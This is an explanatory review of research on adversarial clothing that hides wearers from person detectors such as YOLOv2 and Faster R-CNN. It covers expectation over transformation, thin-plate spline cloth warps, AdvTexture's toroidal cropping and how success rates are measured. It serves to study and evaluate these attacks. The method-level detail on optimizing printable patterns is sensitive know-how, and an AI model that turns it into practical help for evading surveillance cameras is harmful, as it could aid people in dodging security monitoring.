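# Adversarial clothing that evades person detectors on a moving wearer

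## Person detectors, printed patterns and moving cloth

Adversarial clothing carries a printed pattern that makes person-detection software miss the wearer, though people can still see them easily. The pattern works because researchers compute it from the software's own responses, changing the colours step by step to lower the score for "person". *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection of one billion surveillance cameras worldwide in 2021, which could supply images to such software. Research groups generally publish the patterns to warn about the security of these systems.

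In 2019, a pattern on a flat board was enough to hide the person holding it from a person detector. Hiding someone with a patterned shirt is harder because cloth bends, folds and turns with the body. A pattern computed as a flat rectangle may never appear in that shape on camera.

### How a detector turns an image into boxes

A person detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the people in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Two designs, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, appear often in research on adversarial clothing.

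YOLO locates and classifies objects in one pass over the image. The version in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, 98 in all. Each box has a centre, a width, a height and a confidence, which estimates the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by how well the box fits that object. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For each cell, the network also estimates the probability that an object there belongs to each class, and multiplying the probability for "person" by a box's confidence gives that box's person score. YOLOv2, the usual target of the early garments, has a finer grid and predicts five boxes per cell. It divides an image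 of 416 × 416 pixels into 13 × 13 cells, which gives 845 candidate boxes.

Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), detects objects in two stages. One network slides over a map of the image's features. At each of roughly 2,400 positions, it scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes for "objectness", the likelihood that a box contains any object. Another network then classifies the highest-scoring regions (300 per image in the original tests) as person, car, background and so on.

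Either way, the raw output contains far too many boxes. The software drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold. It then usually applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Some recent detectors skip this step. YOLO26, released in January 2026, is trained to output one box per object (Chakrabarty, *YOLO26*, 2026), but the early garments targeted detectors that rely on suppression.

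This redundancy makes detectors hard to fool. According to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes typically overlap a single object. If a pattern lowers the score of only the best box, suppression keeps the next best and the detector still finds the person. A successful pattern has to push the scores of all the boxes below the threshold at once.

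### Computing a pattern

Training a detector means adjusting its internal weights until it draws the right boxes. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern instead. Because the detector is a chain of differentiable calculations, software can work backwards from the person score to compute how a small change in each pixel's color would affect that score. These sensitivities form the gradient. The attacker changes every pixel's color slightly in the direction that lowers the score, runs the detector again, and repeats this thousands of times. This process, called gradient descent, requires access to the detector's weights. The finished pattern may or may not transfer, which is the researchers' term for also working on a detector that was not used to make it.

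A pattern tuned on one photograph tends to fail once the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the movement into the optimization. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimizes a pattern for its average effect over many random changes of view, light and shape. Adapted to a person detector, the objective fits on one line:

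$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,f(t(x,\delta))\,\big] + \lambda\, g(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $x$ is a photograph or video frame with a person in it. The random transformation $t$ rotates, rescales, darkens or warps the pattern and pastes it onto the person. The loss $f$ is high when the detector still finds the person in the resulting image. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $x$ and $t$, which is impossible to compute exactly, so the software estimates it at each step from a new random batch. The last term, $g$, penalizes roughness because a camera will not pick up detail at the scale of single pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

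$f$ can be chosen in different ways. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the highest person score among the boxes that sufficiently overlap the wearer, so once the optimizer has lowered one box's score, it moves on to the next highest. Wu and colleagues sum a penalty over all the candidate boxes, but a box's penalty falls to zero once its score is safely below the detection threshold, so the optimizer doesn't keep lowering the scores of boxes that are no longer detected.

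Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on an image classifier, which names the main object in a picture and draws no boxes. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface and photographed it 100 times from a variety of viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs. A baseball optimized to be labelled "espresso" succeeded in 59%. EOT averages only over the transformations its users choose to include. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that they had to approximate the true range, because capturing it exactly would take a perfect model of all the physics involved. Widening the range also generally requires a stronger change to the surface. For a rigid object like the turtle, it was largely enough to vary the distance, rotation, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. For a shirt, $t$ also has to include the ways cloth moves and changes shape.

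### The board patch of 2019

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, appear to have been the first to hide people from detectors with a printed pattern. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People vary in build, pose and dress, and no spot on a person is as easy to locate as the middle of a sign.

They ran YOLOv2 over pedestrian photographs from the public Inria dataset and pasted the current version of the pattern at a fixed place in each box the detector drew. Before pasting, they rotated the pattern by up to 20 degrees either way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. They then ran the detector again and updated the pattern. Their loss combined the highest objectness score left in the image with penalties for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and for colours outside a printer's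 range.

It turned out to matter which score they pushed down. Lowering only the probability of the class "person" tended to make the detector switch to a different class. Lowering the product of the class and object scores produced, in one run, a patch that looked like a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone worked best. With the patches pasted into test photographs and a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 77.58% of people behind the class-only patch, 39.31% behind the product patch and 26.46% behind the objectness patch. A patch of random noise left 87.14% detectable, so merely covering part of the body accounts for only a small share of the effect. (The figure without any patch is 100% by construction, because Thys and colleagues took the detector's own boxes as the truth.)

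Thys and colleagues then printed a patch about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it in front of them. The patch generally worked well, though they gave no success rate for the footage. The holder had to keep it near the centre of the body, where the optimization had always placed it. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Thys and colleagues expected that a sophisticated clothing simulation would allow them to design a T-shirt print with the same effect.

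### What counts as a success

Later work mostly reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images or frames in which the detector does not correctly detect the wearer. This rate depends heavily on what counts as a correct detection. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) count the wearer as correctly detected if at least one predicted box has a confidence above the chosen threshold and an IoU greater than 0.5 with the true box, which they drew by hand.

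In a hypothetical frame, the wearer's true box is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall. The detector returns two boxes for "person". The larger, 100 by 270 pixels, covers everything but the feet and has a confidence of 0.45. The smaller, 100 by 90 pixels, covers only the head and shoulders and has a confidence of 0.85. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.9 and 0.3. Their IoU with each other is one third, so both survive non-maximum suppression if its limit is 0.4.

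| Confidence threshold | IoU threshold | Does the frame count as a success for the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes: the large box scores too low and the small one overlaps too little |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | No: the large box counts as a detection |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | No: the small box counts as a detection |
| 0.9 | 0.5 or 0.1 | Yes: neither box scores high enough |

Hu and colleagues average the ASR over nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the result depends less on one arbitrary threshold. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the attack in the invented frame would succeed at five of the nine, so the frame would contribute about 0.56.

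Small boxes do occur in practice. Wu and colleagues found that when detectors did pick up a person in one of the team's printed shirts, they tended to produce several fragmentary boxes. The team classed a frame as a "partial success" if the box covered less than half of the person. A guard would probably still respond to a confident box around somebody's head, so an ASR based on a high IoU threshold may overstate how well the garment works.

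The confidence threshold can also make the clothing seem more effective than it is, if it is set so high that the detector misses people in ordinary clothes. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, at which both of their detectors still found more than 97% of normally dressed people. In their digital tests, they also required the detector to find a second person in the frame without the pattern.

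### From a board to a shirt

A board held up to a camera stays flat and fully visible, but a shirt stretches over the chest, wrinkles with every step, and loses parts of its print in folds or behind an arm. As the wearer turns, only a strip of the pattern stays in view, and eventually none of it does. Hu and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem. Facing one camera doesn't solve it, because surveillance systems often have several, as Nguyen and colleagues note. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 2019 patch printed on a shirt hid a moving wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. Garments designed for the body's shape also work less well in motion. *3D Invisible Cloak*, a 2020 paper on prints optimized for curvature, wrinkles, viewing angle and occlusion, reports success rates of up to 100% for static wearers and 77% for moving ones.

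Cloth causes only some of the losses. Adversarial patterns usually score lower in physical tests, on camera footage of people wearing printed garments, than in digital tests, on composited or rendered images. Wu and colleagues investigated why using "paper dolls", printed photographs of people that they dressed in paper patches and photographed again. Even without fabric, the patches were much weaker than in the digital test. Wu and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the imaging process, meaning pixelation, compression and the camera's own processing. The gap between digital and physical scores is therefore a poor measure of how badly a cloth model fits.

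The same group also printed sweatshirts, the best of which had a success rate of about 50% against YOLOv2 in still photographs. Oddly, training with random smooth warps, meant to imitate crumpled fabric, made the shirts less effective. Wu and colleagues suspected that the warps made the optimization too hard. If so, a cloth model has to be realistic without making the pattern too hard to optimize.

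One way to get more realistic cloth into $t$ is to build the garment in 3D. A mesh represents its surface as connected triangles, and a UV map links each point on that surface to a point on a flat texture image, which here is the print. Most surfaces do not flatten without cuts or distortion (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing*, 2026), so the map usually divides them into pieces that meet at seams, like a sewing pattern.

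A differentiable renderer draws the 3D scene as a camera would record it and can compute how each pixel would change if the texture changed. An attacker can then calculate the gradient of the person score with respect to the print, working back through the rendered image. Athalye and colleagues simplify this by treating each rendered pixel, for a given pose, camera and light, as a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Gradients with respect to the shape are harder to compute because a pixel switches abruptly from one triangle to another. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) covers this problem in detail, but an attacker who only wants to change the print doesn't need the shape gradients.

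Rendered folds can be unrealistic, though, so a pattern that scores well on rendered cloth may not work as well on a shirt someone is wearing. For garments designed since 2020, the remaining questions are how accurately the cloth models reproduce real fabric and how well the garments still evade detectors when the wearer moves.

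## The adversarial T-shirt of 2020: warping a flat print

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed the first garment based on a model of moving cloth in *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt*. Their method used no 3D scene. It treated the print as a flat picture and warped it the way a real shirt had bent on camera. They filmed people wearing a T-shirt with a checkerboard print, used the footage to work out how the cloth had moved, and optimized a single pattern to work under all the recorded movements. In 2020, Xu and colleagues published a revised version with more test footage and slightly lower success rates.

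### Recording the cloth

Software can locate the corners of a checkerboard very precisely, so engineers use checkerboards to calibrate cameras. The checkerboard on the T-shirt has 128 corners where squares meet, arranged in an 8 × 16 grid. Each corner marks a fixed spot on the fabric, so tracking it from frame to frame shows how that spot moves.

In each video, Xu and colleagues picked one frame as the anchor and compared the other frames with it. Someone is wearing the shirt in the anchor frame too, so the starting shape is only roughly flat. The appendix to *Adversarial T-shirt*, the 2020 paper, explains how they matched the points between two frames:

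1. Someone marks the four corners of the cloth region by hand in both frames. These corners determine a perspective transformation, the change in outline that a flat board would show if it or the camera moved. Applying it brings the two frames roughly into line.
2. A checkerboard detector looks for the 128 points in each frame. It usually finds them all, and each point's place in the grid then identifies its partner.
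3. If some points are missing, the software takes each point in one frame, finds the nearest point in the other, and accepts the pair if the distance is within a set tolerance. Points without a partner drop out.

This gives at most 128 measured movements. Nearly all of a print's pixels lie between the measured points, so the method also needs a rule for moving those pixels.

### The thin-plate spline

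Xu and colleagues used a thin-plate spline (TPS), a smooth warp that moves chosen control points to given places and bends as little as possible between them. In *Principal Warps*, Bookstein (1989) explains the name with a thin steel plate pinned at certain heights at a few points. The rest of the plate settles into the shape that takes the least energy to bend. In a warp, the height of one plate at each point gives the horizontal movement of the pixel there, and the height of a second plate gives the vertical movement.

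For a pixel at position $(\phi,\psi)$ in the anchor frame, the displacement in either direction is

$$\Delta(\phi,\psi) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

where $n$ is the number of control points and $r_i$ is the pixel's distance from control point $i$.

The first term, $a_0$, moves every pixel by the same amount. The terms with $a_1$ and $a_2$ make the movement change steadily across the image, which allows for stretching, shearing and rotation. Together these three terms are the affine part of the warp, which lifts and tilts the steel plate without bending it, so straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel.

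The sum does the bending. Each control point contributes a surface of the same shape, $U$, centred on itself, and the weight $c_i$ sets how far that surface pushes the plate up or down. The formula for $U$ comes from the physics of the plate. Of all the surfaces that pass through the given heights, the one built from these pieces has the lowest bending energy:

$$I = \iint \left(\Delta_{\phi\phi}^2 + 2\Delta_{\phi\psi}^2 + \Delta_{\psi\psi}^2\right) d\phi\, d\psi$$

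The subscripts stand for second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope changes. A sharp bend has large second derivatives, so its energy is high.

To find the weights, the software solves a system of linear equations:

$$\begin{bmatrix} K & P \\ P^{T} & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} c \\ a \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \hat\Delta \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The vector $c$ holds the $n$ weights, $a$ holds the three affine coefficients, and $\hat\Delta$ holds the measured displacements of the control points. Entry $(i, j)$ of $K$ is $U$ evaluated at the distance between control points $i$ and $j$. Row $i$ of $P$ is $(1, \phi_i, \psi_i)$, where $(\phi_i, \psi_i)$ is the position of control point $i$.

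Each of the top $n$ rows requires the formula to give the measured displacement at one control point. That makes $n$ equations for $n+3$ unknowns. The bottom three rows supply the missing equations by requiring the weights to add up to zero, as must the weights multiplied by the points' horizontal positions and by their vertical positions. Donato and Belongie (2002), in *Approximate Thin Plate Spline Mappings*, explain that the bending energy would be infinite without these conditions. With all 128 points, the computer solves 131 equations once for the horizontal displacement and once for the vertical.

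The equations for this step make the warp pass exactly through every detected point, although Xu and colleagues call it a regression. If the checkerboard detector misplaces a corner, the warp reproduces the error. Donato and Belongie also describe a version for noisy measurements, which adds a constant to the diagonal of $K$ to make the surface smoother but lets it miss the points slightly.

### A worked example

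In a simple example, four control points sit at the corners of a square, $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and a fifth sits at the centre. The corners stay fixed while the centre moves 0.1 to the right. Nothing moves vertically, so there is only one system to solve.

The arrangement is symmetrical, so all four corners have the same weight $c$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are zero. The weights have to add up to zero, which makes the centre weight $-4c$. The distances between control points are $\sqrt2$ from the centre to a corner, 2 along a side and $2\sqrt2$ along a diagonal. With natural logarithms, $U$ takes the values 0.693, 2.773 and 8.318 at these distances, and $U(0) = 0$. Two equations remain:

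$$\text{centre:}\quad a_0 + 4c(0.693) = 0.1$$

$$\text{corner:}\quad a_0 + c\,(2 \times 2.773 + 8.318) - 4c(0.693) = 0$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $-8.318c = 0.1$. The corner weights are therefore about −0.0120, the centre weight is 0.0481 and $a_0$ is 0.1333. (Bookstein defines $U$ as $r^2\log r^2$, which is twice as large, so the same warp would have weights half this size.)

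At the point (0.5, 0), halfway from the centre to the right-hand side, the constant contributes 0.1333, the four corners contribute −0.0494 and the centre contributes −0.0083. The point moves by about 0.076. Repeating the calculation along the same line gives a gentle decline:

| Distance from the centre | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement to the right | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.056 | 0.037 |

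Moving one point also moves the points around it, and the movement fades smoothly. Even the midpoint of the right-hand side moves by 0.037, though the corners above and below it stay fixed. The part of the print between the centre and that midpoint gets about 6% shorter, and the spline spreads this shortening along its whole length. Real cloth could instead stay flat almost everywhere and gather the extra material in one narrow fold.

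A sharper bend requires control points that are closer together. If the square were half as wide and the centre still moved by 0.1, all the weights would be four times as large, and so would the bending energy. The size of the checkerboard's squares limits how fine a wrinkle the method can record. Bookstein developed the warp to compare biological shapes and remarked that folds do not arise there, but they do arise in a T-shirt.

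### One pattern for all the warps

Xu and colleagues fitted the warps before they started on the pattern. During optimization they pasted the current pattern into each training frame, using warps from the fitted set:

$$x_i' = t_{\text{env}}\Big(A_i + t_{\text{person}}\big(B_i - C_i + M_i \circ t_{\text{TPS}}(\delta + v)\big)\Big)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The software adds random noise $v$ to the pattern $\delta$, to allow for inexact printing, and bends the result with a fitted warp, $t_{\text{TPS}}$. The mask $M_i$ equals 1 inside the shirt region of frame $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it pixel by pixel trims the warped pattern to the shirt. $B_i$ is the part of the frame that contains the wearer, and $C_i$ is the original shirt region, which the pattern replaces. The transformation $t_{\text{person}}$ then acts at random on the wearer's whole box,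 and can shrink it to half its size or double it, change the contrast by up to 20% and blur the image. Finally, the software puts back the background $A_i$ and varies the brightness of the frame with $t_{\text{env}}$.

The researchers treated colour separately, because a printer and a phone camera both alter it. They printed a palette of 960 colours on a T-shirt, photographed it, and fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the photographed colour from the digital one. The optimizer could then use the colours a camera would record.

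The rest of the procedure is the EOT optimization already described, with the fitted warps among the random transformations. The loss depends on the highest-scoring box around the wearer, and any score below a set floor counts as the floor. Once every box in a frame scores below the floor, the frame stops influencing the optimization, and further updates come from frames and warps where the detector still finds the wearer.

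With a smoothness weight of $\lambda = 1$, the pattern evaded YOLOv2 in 82% of digital test frames but only 51% of physical ones. The rates were 74% and 57% with $\lambda = 3$, and 69% and 55% with $\lambda = 5$. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor physical result at $\lambda = 1$ to fine detail that the camera did not capture well, and they settled on $\lambda = 3$. Their main physical result is therefore the best of three settings, chosen partly by looking at the physical scores, and may slightly overstate how well the pattern evades detection.

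### Footage and success rates

The main text of the 2020 paper lists 40 training videos with 2,003 frames, plus 10 videos for the digital test. The appendix instead splits a total of 2,003 frames between 30 training videos (1,469 frames) and 10 videos for the digital test (534 frames). The appendix is probably right, since the 2019 draft also has 30 training videos and 10 test videos, with different people in the two sets. The videos are set in an office, an elevator, a hallway and two streets. Half show one person and half show several.

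For the physical test, Xu and colleagues made a shirt with the finished pattern and filmed 24 videos (928 frames) of people moving in it. A quarter of these come from a place not shown in the training footage, and another quarter from a third street. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so the 928 frames provide much less evidence than 928 independent photographs would.

They compared three prints. The TPS print was made with the full method. The affine-only print was made without the TPS warps, so the pattern was shifted, scaled and tilted during training but never bent. The third print uses the method of Thys and colleagues, who designed their patch for a flat board. In the 2019 draft, Xu and colleagues retrained that patch on their own videos and made it the same size as their own print. The YOLOv2 columns below come from the 2020 paper and the Faster R-CNN columns from the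 draft, which gives no figure for two combinations.

| Print | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | 74% | 57% | 65% | 52% |
| Affine-only | 48% | 37% | 36% | – |
| Board patch on a shirt | 24% | 18% | – | 11% |

Faster R-CNN was harder to fool than YOLOv2, perhaps partly because the draft set a lower confidence threshold for it (0.6 against 0.7), which makes the wearer harder to hide. The draft's YOLOv2 figures for the TPS print, 79% digital and 63% physical, are five or six points above the final ones, so its Faster R-CNN figures may be somewhat high as well. A print optimized against one detector had little effect on the other.

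People usually compare the TPS-trained print's 57% with the board patch's 18%, a difference of 39 percentage points. Only about half of that difference comes from modelling the cloth. The affine-only print, trained without any bending, already scores 37%, 19 points more than the board patch. Adding the TPS warps brings the other 20 points.

All three prints also lost about a quarter of their digital success rate when worn. If badly modelled cloth were the main cause, the loss would probably differ between a print trained with bending and one trained without it. The similar losses suggest a common cause, such as the camera, which fits what Wu and colleagues found with their paper dolls.

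### Helpful warps and accurate warps

An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. This one is fairly convincing evidence that the warps help. The TPS print did better against both detectors in the digital test and against YOLOv2 on real cloth. The physical result matters most because the fabric there bends on its own instead of being warped by a formula.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Xu and colleagues filmed further tests with five new people and two phones. In an office, the TPS print succeeded in 73% of frames and the affine-only print in 69%. The rates were 65% and 53% in a parking lot, and 54% and 51% at a crossroad. These gaps of 4, 12 and 3 points are much smaller than the 20 points in the main test, though the gap was wide again when the wearer crouched. *DePatch* (2024) notes that the training videos are private, so outsiders cannot easily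 repeat the comparison.

The success rates in the ablation don't show whether the warps are accurate, although Nguyen and colleagues write that TPS maps the pattern onto the body "precisely with actual deformation such as wrinkles". Training on almost any kind of bending might make a pattern less dependent on its exact shape, so it would hold up better under real folds even if the training warps looked nothing like them. To rule this out, one could train another print on random warps of the same average size. If the print trained on fitted warps still did better, the likely reason would be that those warps resemble real cloth.

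One could also measure the accuracy directly by fitting the spline to some of the 128 points and checking where it puts the rest. Donato and Belongie ran this kind of test on an artificial grid of 144 points about 10 units apart. When they fitted the warp to 30% of the points, the mean squared error over the grid was below 2, or a typical error of less than 1.5 units. But they had distorted the grid with a thin-plate spline, so one would expect a good fit. They also found that the warp was poor in areas with few control points. On a shirt, those would tend to be where a fold or an arm hides the checkerboard.

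### From posters to sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues also used thin-plate splines for the random warps that made their sweatshirts less effective. They compared the same patterns on flat posters and on clothes.

They trained on 10,000 photographs of people from COCO, a large public image collection. Their main measure was average precision (AP), which summarizes a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. In the digital test, YOLOv2's AP for people was 63.6 without a patch. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0, and the optimized pattern lowered it to 10.7.

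Next, they printed the patterns as posters and took 630 photographs. All the patterns were weaker in print, but the one that had done best digitally still did best. The same poster did poorly when held upside down, so the particular arrangement of shapes mattered, not just the busy texture. Rotation, shear and lighting changes during training helped less than one might expect. A pattern trained with only resizing did worse on AP but came close in success rate.

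They printed eight designs on shirts and photographed a wearer at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Including control photographs of ordinary clothes, they took 360 pictures, or 40 per design. With 40 photographs, the 50% success rate of the YOLOv2 sweatshirts has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between designs may be due to chance. Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones. Repeating the pattern in mirror image to cover the whole shirt did not make it less effective, although the optimization had not accounted for this.

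The detector FCOS was the easiest to fool with a poster, even though no pattern had been optimized against it, but it was hard to fool with a shirt. FCOS estimates how close each pixel is to the centre of an object, without using reference boxes. Wu and colleagues suggest that a poster hides the pixels at the centre of the body, while a patterned shirt looks more like the clothes in the detector's training photographs. If they are right, part of the effectiveness a pattern loses on a shirt has nothing to do with folds, and a better model of cloth would not recover it.

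The pattern trained on random TPS warps was already weaker than the standard one in the digital test and on flat posters. A poster doesn't crumple, so the weakness there cannot come from a poor imitation of fabric. This supports Wu and colleagues' explanation that the warps made the pattern harder to optimize. The sweatshirt was therefore printed with a pattern that was already weaker, and its poor result is little evidence about whether bending the pattern during training helps on cloth.

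The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that fitted warps help while random ones hurt. Xu and colleagues trained on their own videos of a few people in a few places and tested on moving wearers. Wu and colleagues trained on thousands of unrelated photographs and tested on still pictures, with a different loss and different thresholds. Their random warps may also have been too strong.

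*DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) takes a third approach, simulating creases with a formula that uses no measurements of cloth. The formula picks a random point and a direction on the patch and shifts the pixels in that direction, moving them slightly less the farther they are from the line of the crease. On a square patch, a pixel half a patch-width from the line still moves 87.5% as far as one on the line, so the result is more of a broad shift than a crease.

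Even so, the DAP patch, which was trained with this formula, was much more robust to simulated creases than an earlier, natural-looking patch. The creases cut the earlier patch's success rate against the small detector YOLOv3-tiny from 90% to 31%, while the DAP patch lost only about 9 points. However, the test creases were the same kind used in training, and the two patches also differed in how they were made. Guesmi and colleagues report a 65% success rate on camera, with the wearer about three metres away, moving around and deliberately wrinkling the shirt.

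They also ran into the problem that Wu and colleagues had suspected. The earlier patch came from a generative network, which restricts the pattern to images the network can produce. When Guesmi and colleagues trained such patches with noise, rotation and creases, the patches became weaker, and the detector's average precision rose from 23% to 30% under a tight restriction and from 13% to 22% under a loose one. They blame the network's limited range of images. Changing the pixels directly, as Xu and colleagues also did, gives the optimizer more room to find a pattern that tolerates bending.

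*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) still adds TPS warps to EOT when training its garments. But warping a print doesn't help once the print is out of view. When Hu and colleagues retested the T-shirt pattern and the board patch, both outperformed a random texture when the wearer faced the camera. They designed their own pattern to keep working as the wearer turned.

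## AdvTexture, 2022: a pattern that works in every region of the cloth

The board patch and the T-shirt pattern are each a single picture, so both have the segment-missing problem when a turn or a deep fold blocks the camera's view of part of the picture. In 2022, Hu and colleagues tried to solve this with AdvTexture, a repeating print designed so that any patch-sized piece of the cloth hides the wearer from the detector.

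A simpler remedy is to tile the garment with copies of a patch that already works, so that some of the pattern always faces the camera. But the camera will usually capture the right half of one copy beside the left half of the next, an arrangement that was never tested during optimization.

Another option is to build a 3D model of the wearer and the garment and optimize the print on rendered views from all sides. Hu and colleagues decided against this because rendering software had trouble reproducing the way cloth deforms. They cite an earlier attempt to put adversarial logos on 3D bodies, which succeeded less often on body shapes not used in the optimization. AdvTexture needs no 3D model of the garment. If every region of the cloth works, it doesn't matter which region ends up on the chest and which on the sleeve, and a tailor can cut the cloth into any shape.

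### The expandable generator

The method has two stages. In the first, Hu and colleagues train a neural network, the generator, to turn random numbers into patches. Its input is a grid with 128 random numbers in each cell. A 9 × 9 grid produces a colour image 324 pixels square, and a larger grid produces a larger image without retraining.

The generator can produce larger outputs because it is fully convolutional. Each of its seven layers slides a set of small filters across the grid and computes each new value from the few cells under the filter. The same filters are used at every position, so the weights don't depend on the size of the grid.

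Each piece of the texture therefore depends only on the cells near it. All the cells hold random numbers from the same distribution and go through the same filters, so pieces cut from different places have the same statistics. A generator that has learned to make effective small patches will therefore also make large textures whose pieces are, on average, just as effective. Hu and colleagues prove this for plain convolutions, ignoring the outer border. The generator also has to enlarge the image, turning 9 cells into 324 pixels, so the result holds exactly for shifts by whole cells and only approximately for smaller ones.

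To train the generator, they give each patch $\tau$ an energy, which is low if the patch works well:

$$U(\tau) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(U_{\text{obj}} + \alpha\, U_{\text{TV}}\big)$$

$U_{\text{obj}}$ is the average confidence of the detector's boxes once the software has pasted the patch onto people in photographs. $U_{\text{TV}}$ measures roughness, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Ideally, the generator would produce each patch with a probability proportional to $e^{-U(\tau)}$, so that strong patches are common and weak ones rare. The usual measure of the distance between this ideal and what the generator actually produces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here comes to

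$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}[U(\tau)] - H(\tau) + \text{constant}$$

Minimizing the first term makes the patches effective. The entropy $H$ measures how varied the patches are, and subtracting it stops the generator from producing the same patch for every input. The entropy of a network's output is hard to compute, but the input fully determines the patch, so Hu and colleagues replace the entropy with the mutual information between input and patch (how much one reveals about the other). A second network estimates the mutual information by learning to tell genuine pairs of input and patch from mismatched ones.

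The training also uses EOT, with random changes that include bending the patch with a thin-plate spline. AdvTexture uses no 3D garment but still relies on a rough model of bending. The warps are random, like the ones that weakened Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts, rather than fitted to footage of real cloth. Hu and colleagues compare several variants of their method, but none isolates the effect of the warps, so it is unclear whether they help. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* points out that the optimization is still essentially a patch attack.

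### Toroidal cropping

Random input already gives a usable texture, but some inputs give stronger ones. In the second stage, Hu and colleagues freeze the generator and search for the best input by gradient descent. A whole garment needs a large input grid, which is hard to optimize, so they optimize a unit of 4 × 4 cells and repeat it to cover the cloth. The unit holds 2,048 numbers, compared with about 315,000 colour values in a patch of 324 × 324 pixels.

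A tiled patch tends to fail at the joins between its repeated units. Toroidal cropping includes these joins in the optimization. A crop that runs off the right-hand edge of the unit continues from the left-hand edge, and one that runs off the bottom continues from the top. Joining a sheet's opposite edges in this way makes a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with no edges.

Take a unit of nine cells, lettered *a* to *i*, and a crop of 4 × 4 cells that starts at *h*:

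$$\text{unit} = \begin{bmatrix} a & b & c \\ d & e & f \\ g & h & i \end{bmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{crop} = \begin{bmatrix} h & i & g & h \\ b & c & a & b \\ e & f & d & e \\ h & i & g & h \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row of the crop goes from *h* to *i*, runs off the edge and carries on from *g*. The next row would lie below the unit, so it comes from the unit's top row. In general, if the crop starts at row $p$ and column $q$ of a unit with side $L$, the cell in row $r$ and column $s$ of the crop is

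$$\text{unit}\big[(p + r) \bmod L,\; (q + s) \bmod L\big]$$

where rows and columns count from zero and "mod" is the remainder after division.

Hu and colleagues repeat their 4 × 4 unit and take crops of 9 × 9 cells, so every crop contains each of the unit's cells at least four times. There are only 16 different crops, one for each starting cell. At each step the optimizer picks crops at random, generates patches from them, pastes the patches onto people and adjusts the unit. The generator's filters also reach across the joins, so the colours continue smoothly from one copy to the next.

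AdvTexture optimizes every full-sized crop of the pattern to be effective, so it should cope well when the pattern shifts. It should cope less well when little of the pattern is visible, as happens when the wearer stands side-on, because the optimizer never tests a narrow sliver by itself. The optimization also leaves out deep folds, which bring together two parts of the cloth that were far apart.

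### Tests on flat crops

Hu and colleagues measured the segment-missing problem by cutting patches from each print at increasing distances from the original patch. At a shift of 0, the cut-out is the original patch, and at a shift of 1, the original is entirely outside the frame. The board patch became less effective as the shift increased. Tiling reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it, while AdvTexture remained effective at every shift.

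They also measured YOLOv2's average precision (AP) on the Inria test photographs, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower AP means a stronger attack. As in the 2019 tests, the detector's own boxes served as the ground truth, so the AP without a patch is 1.

| Print | What the software pasted onto people | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | Random crop | 0.963 |
| Board patch | Whole patch | 0.352 |
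| Board patch, tiled | Random crop | 0.827 |
| T-shirt pattern | Whole pattern | 0.744 |
| T-shirt pattern, tiled | Random crop | 0.844 |
| AdvTexture | Random crop | 0.362 |

The whole board patch lowers the AP by 0.648, but a random crop from the tiled version lowers it by only 0.173, so the patch loses nearly three quarters of its effect when it is out of position. A random crop of AdvTexture lowers the AP almost as much as the whole board patch does. The T-shirt pattern's figures are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues trained it on their own videos, not on Inria.

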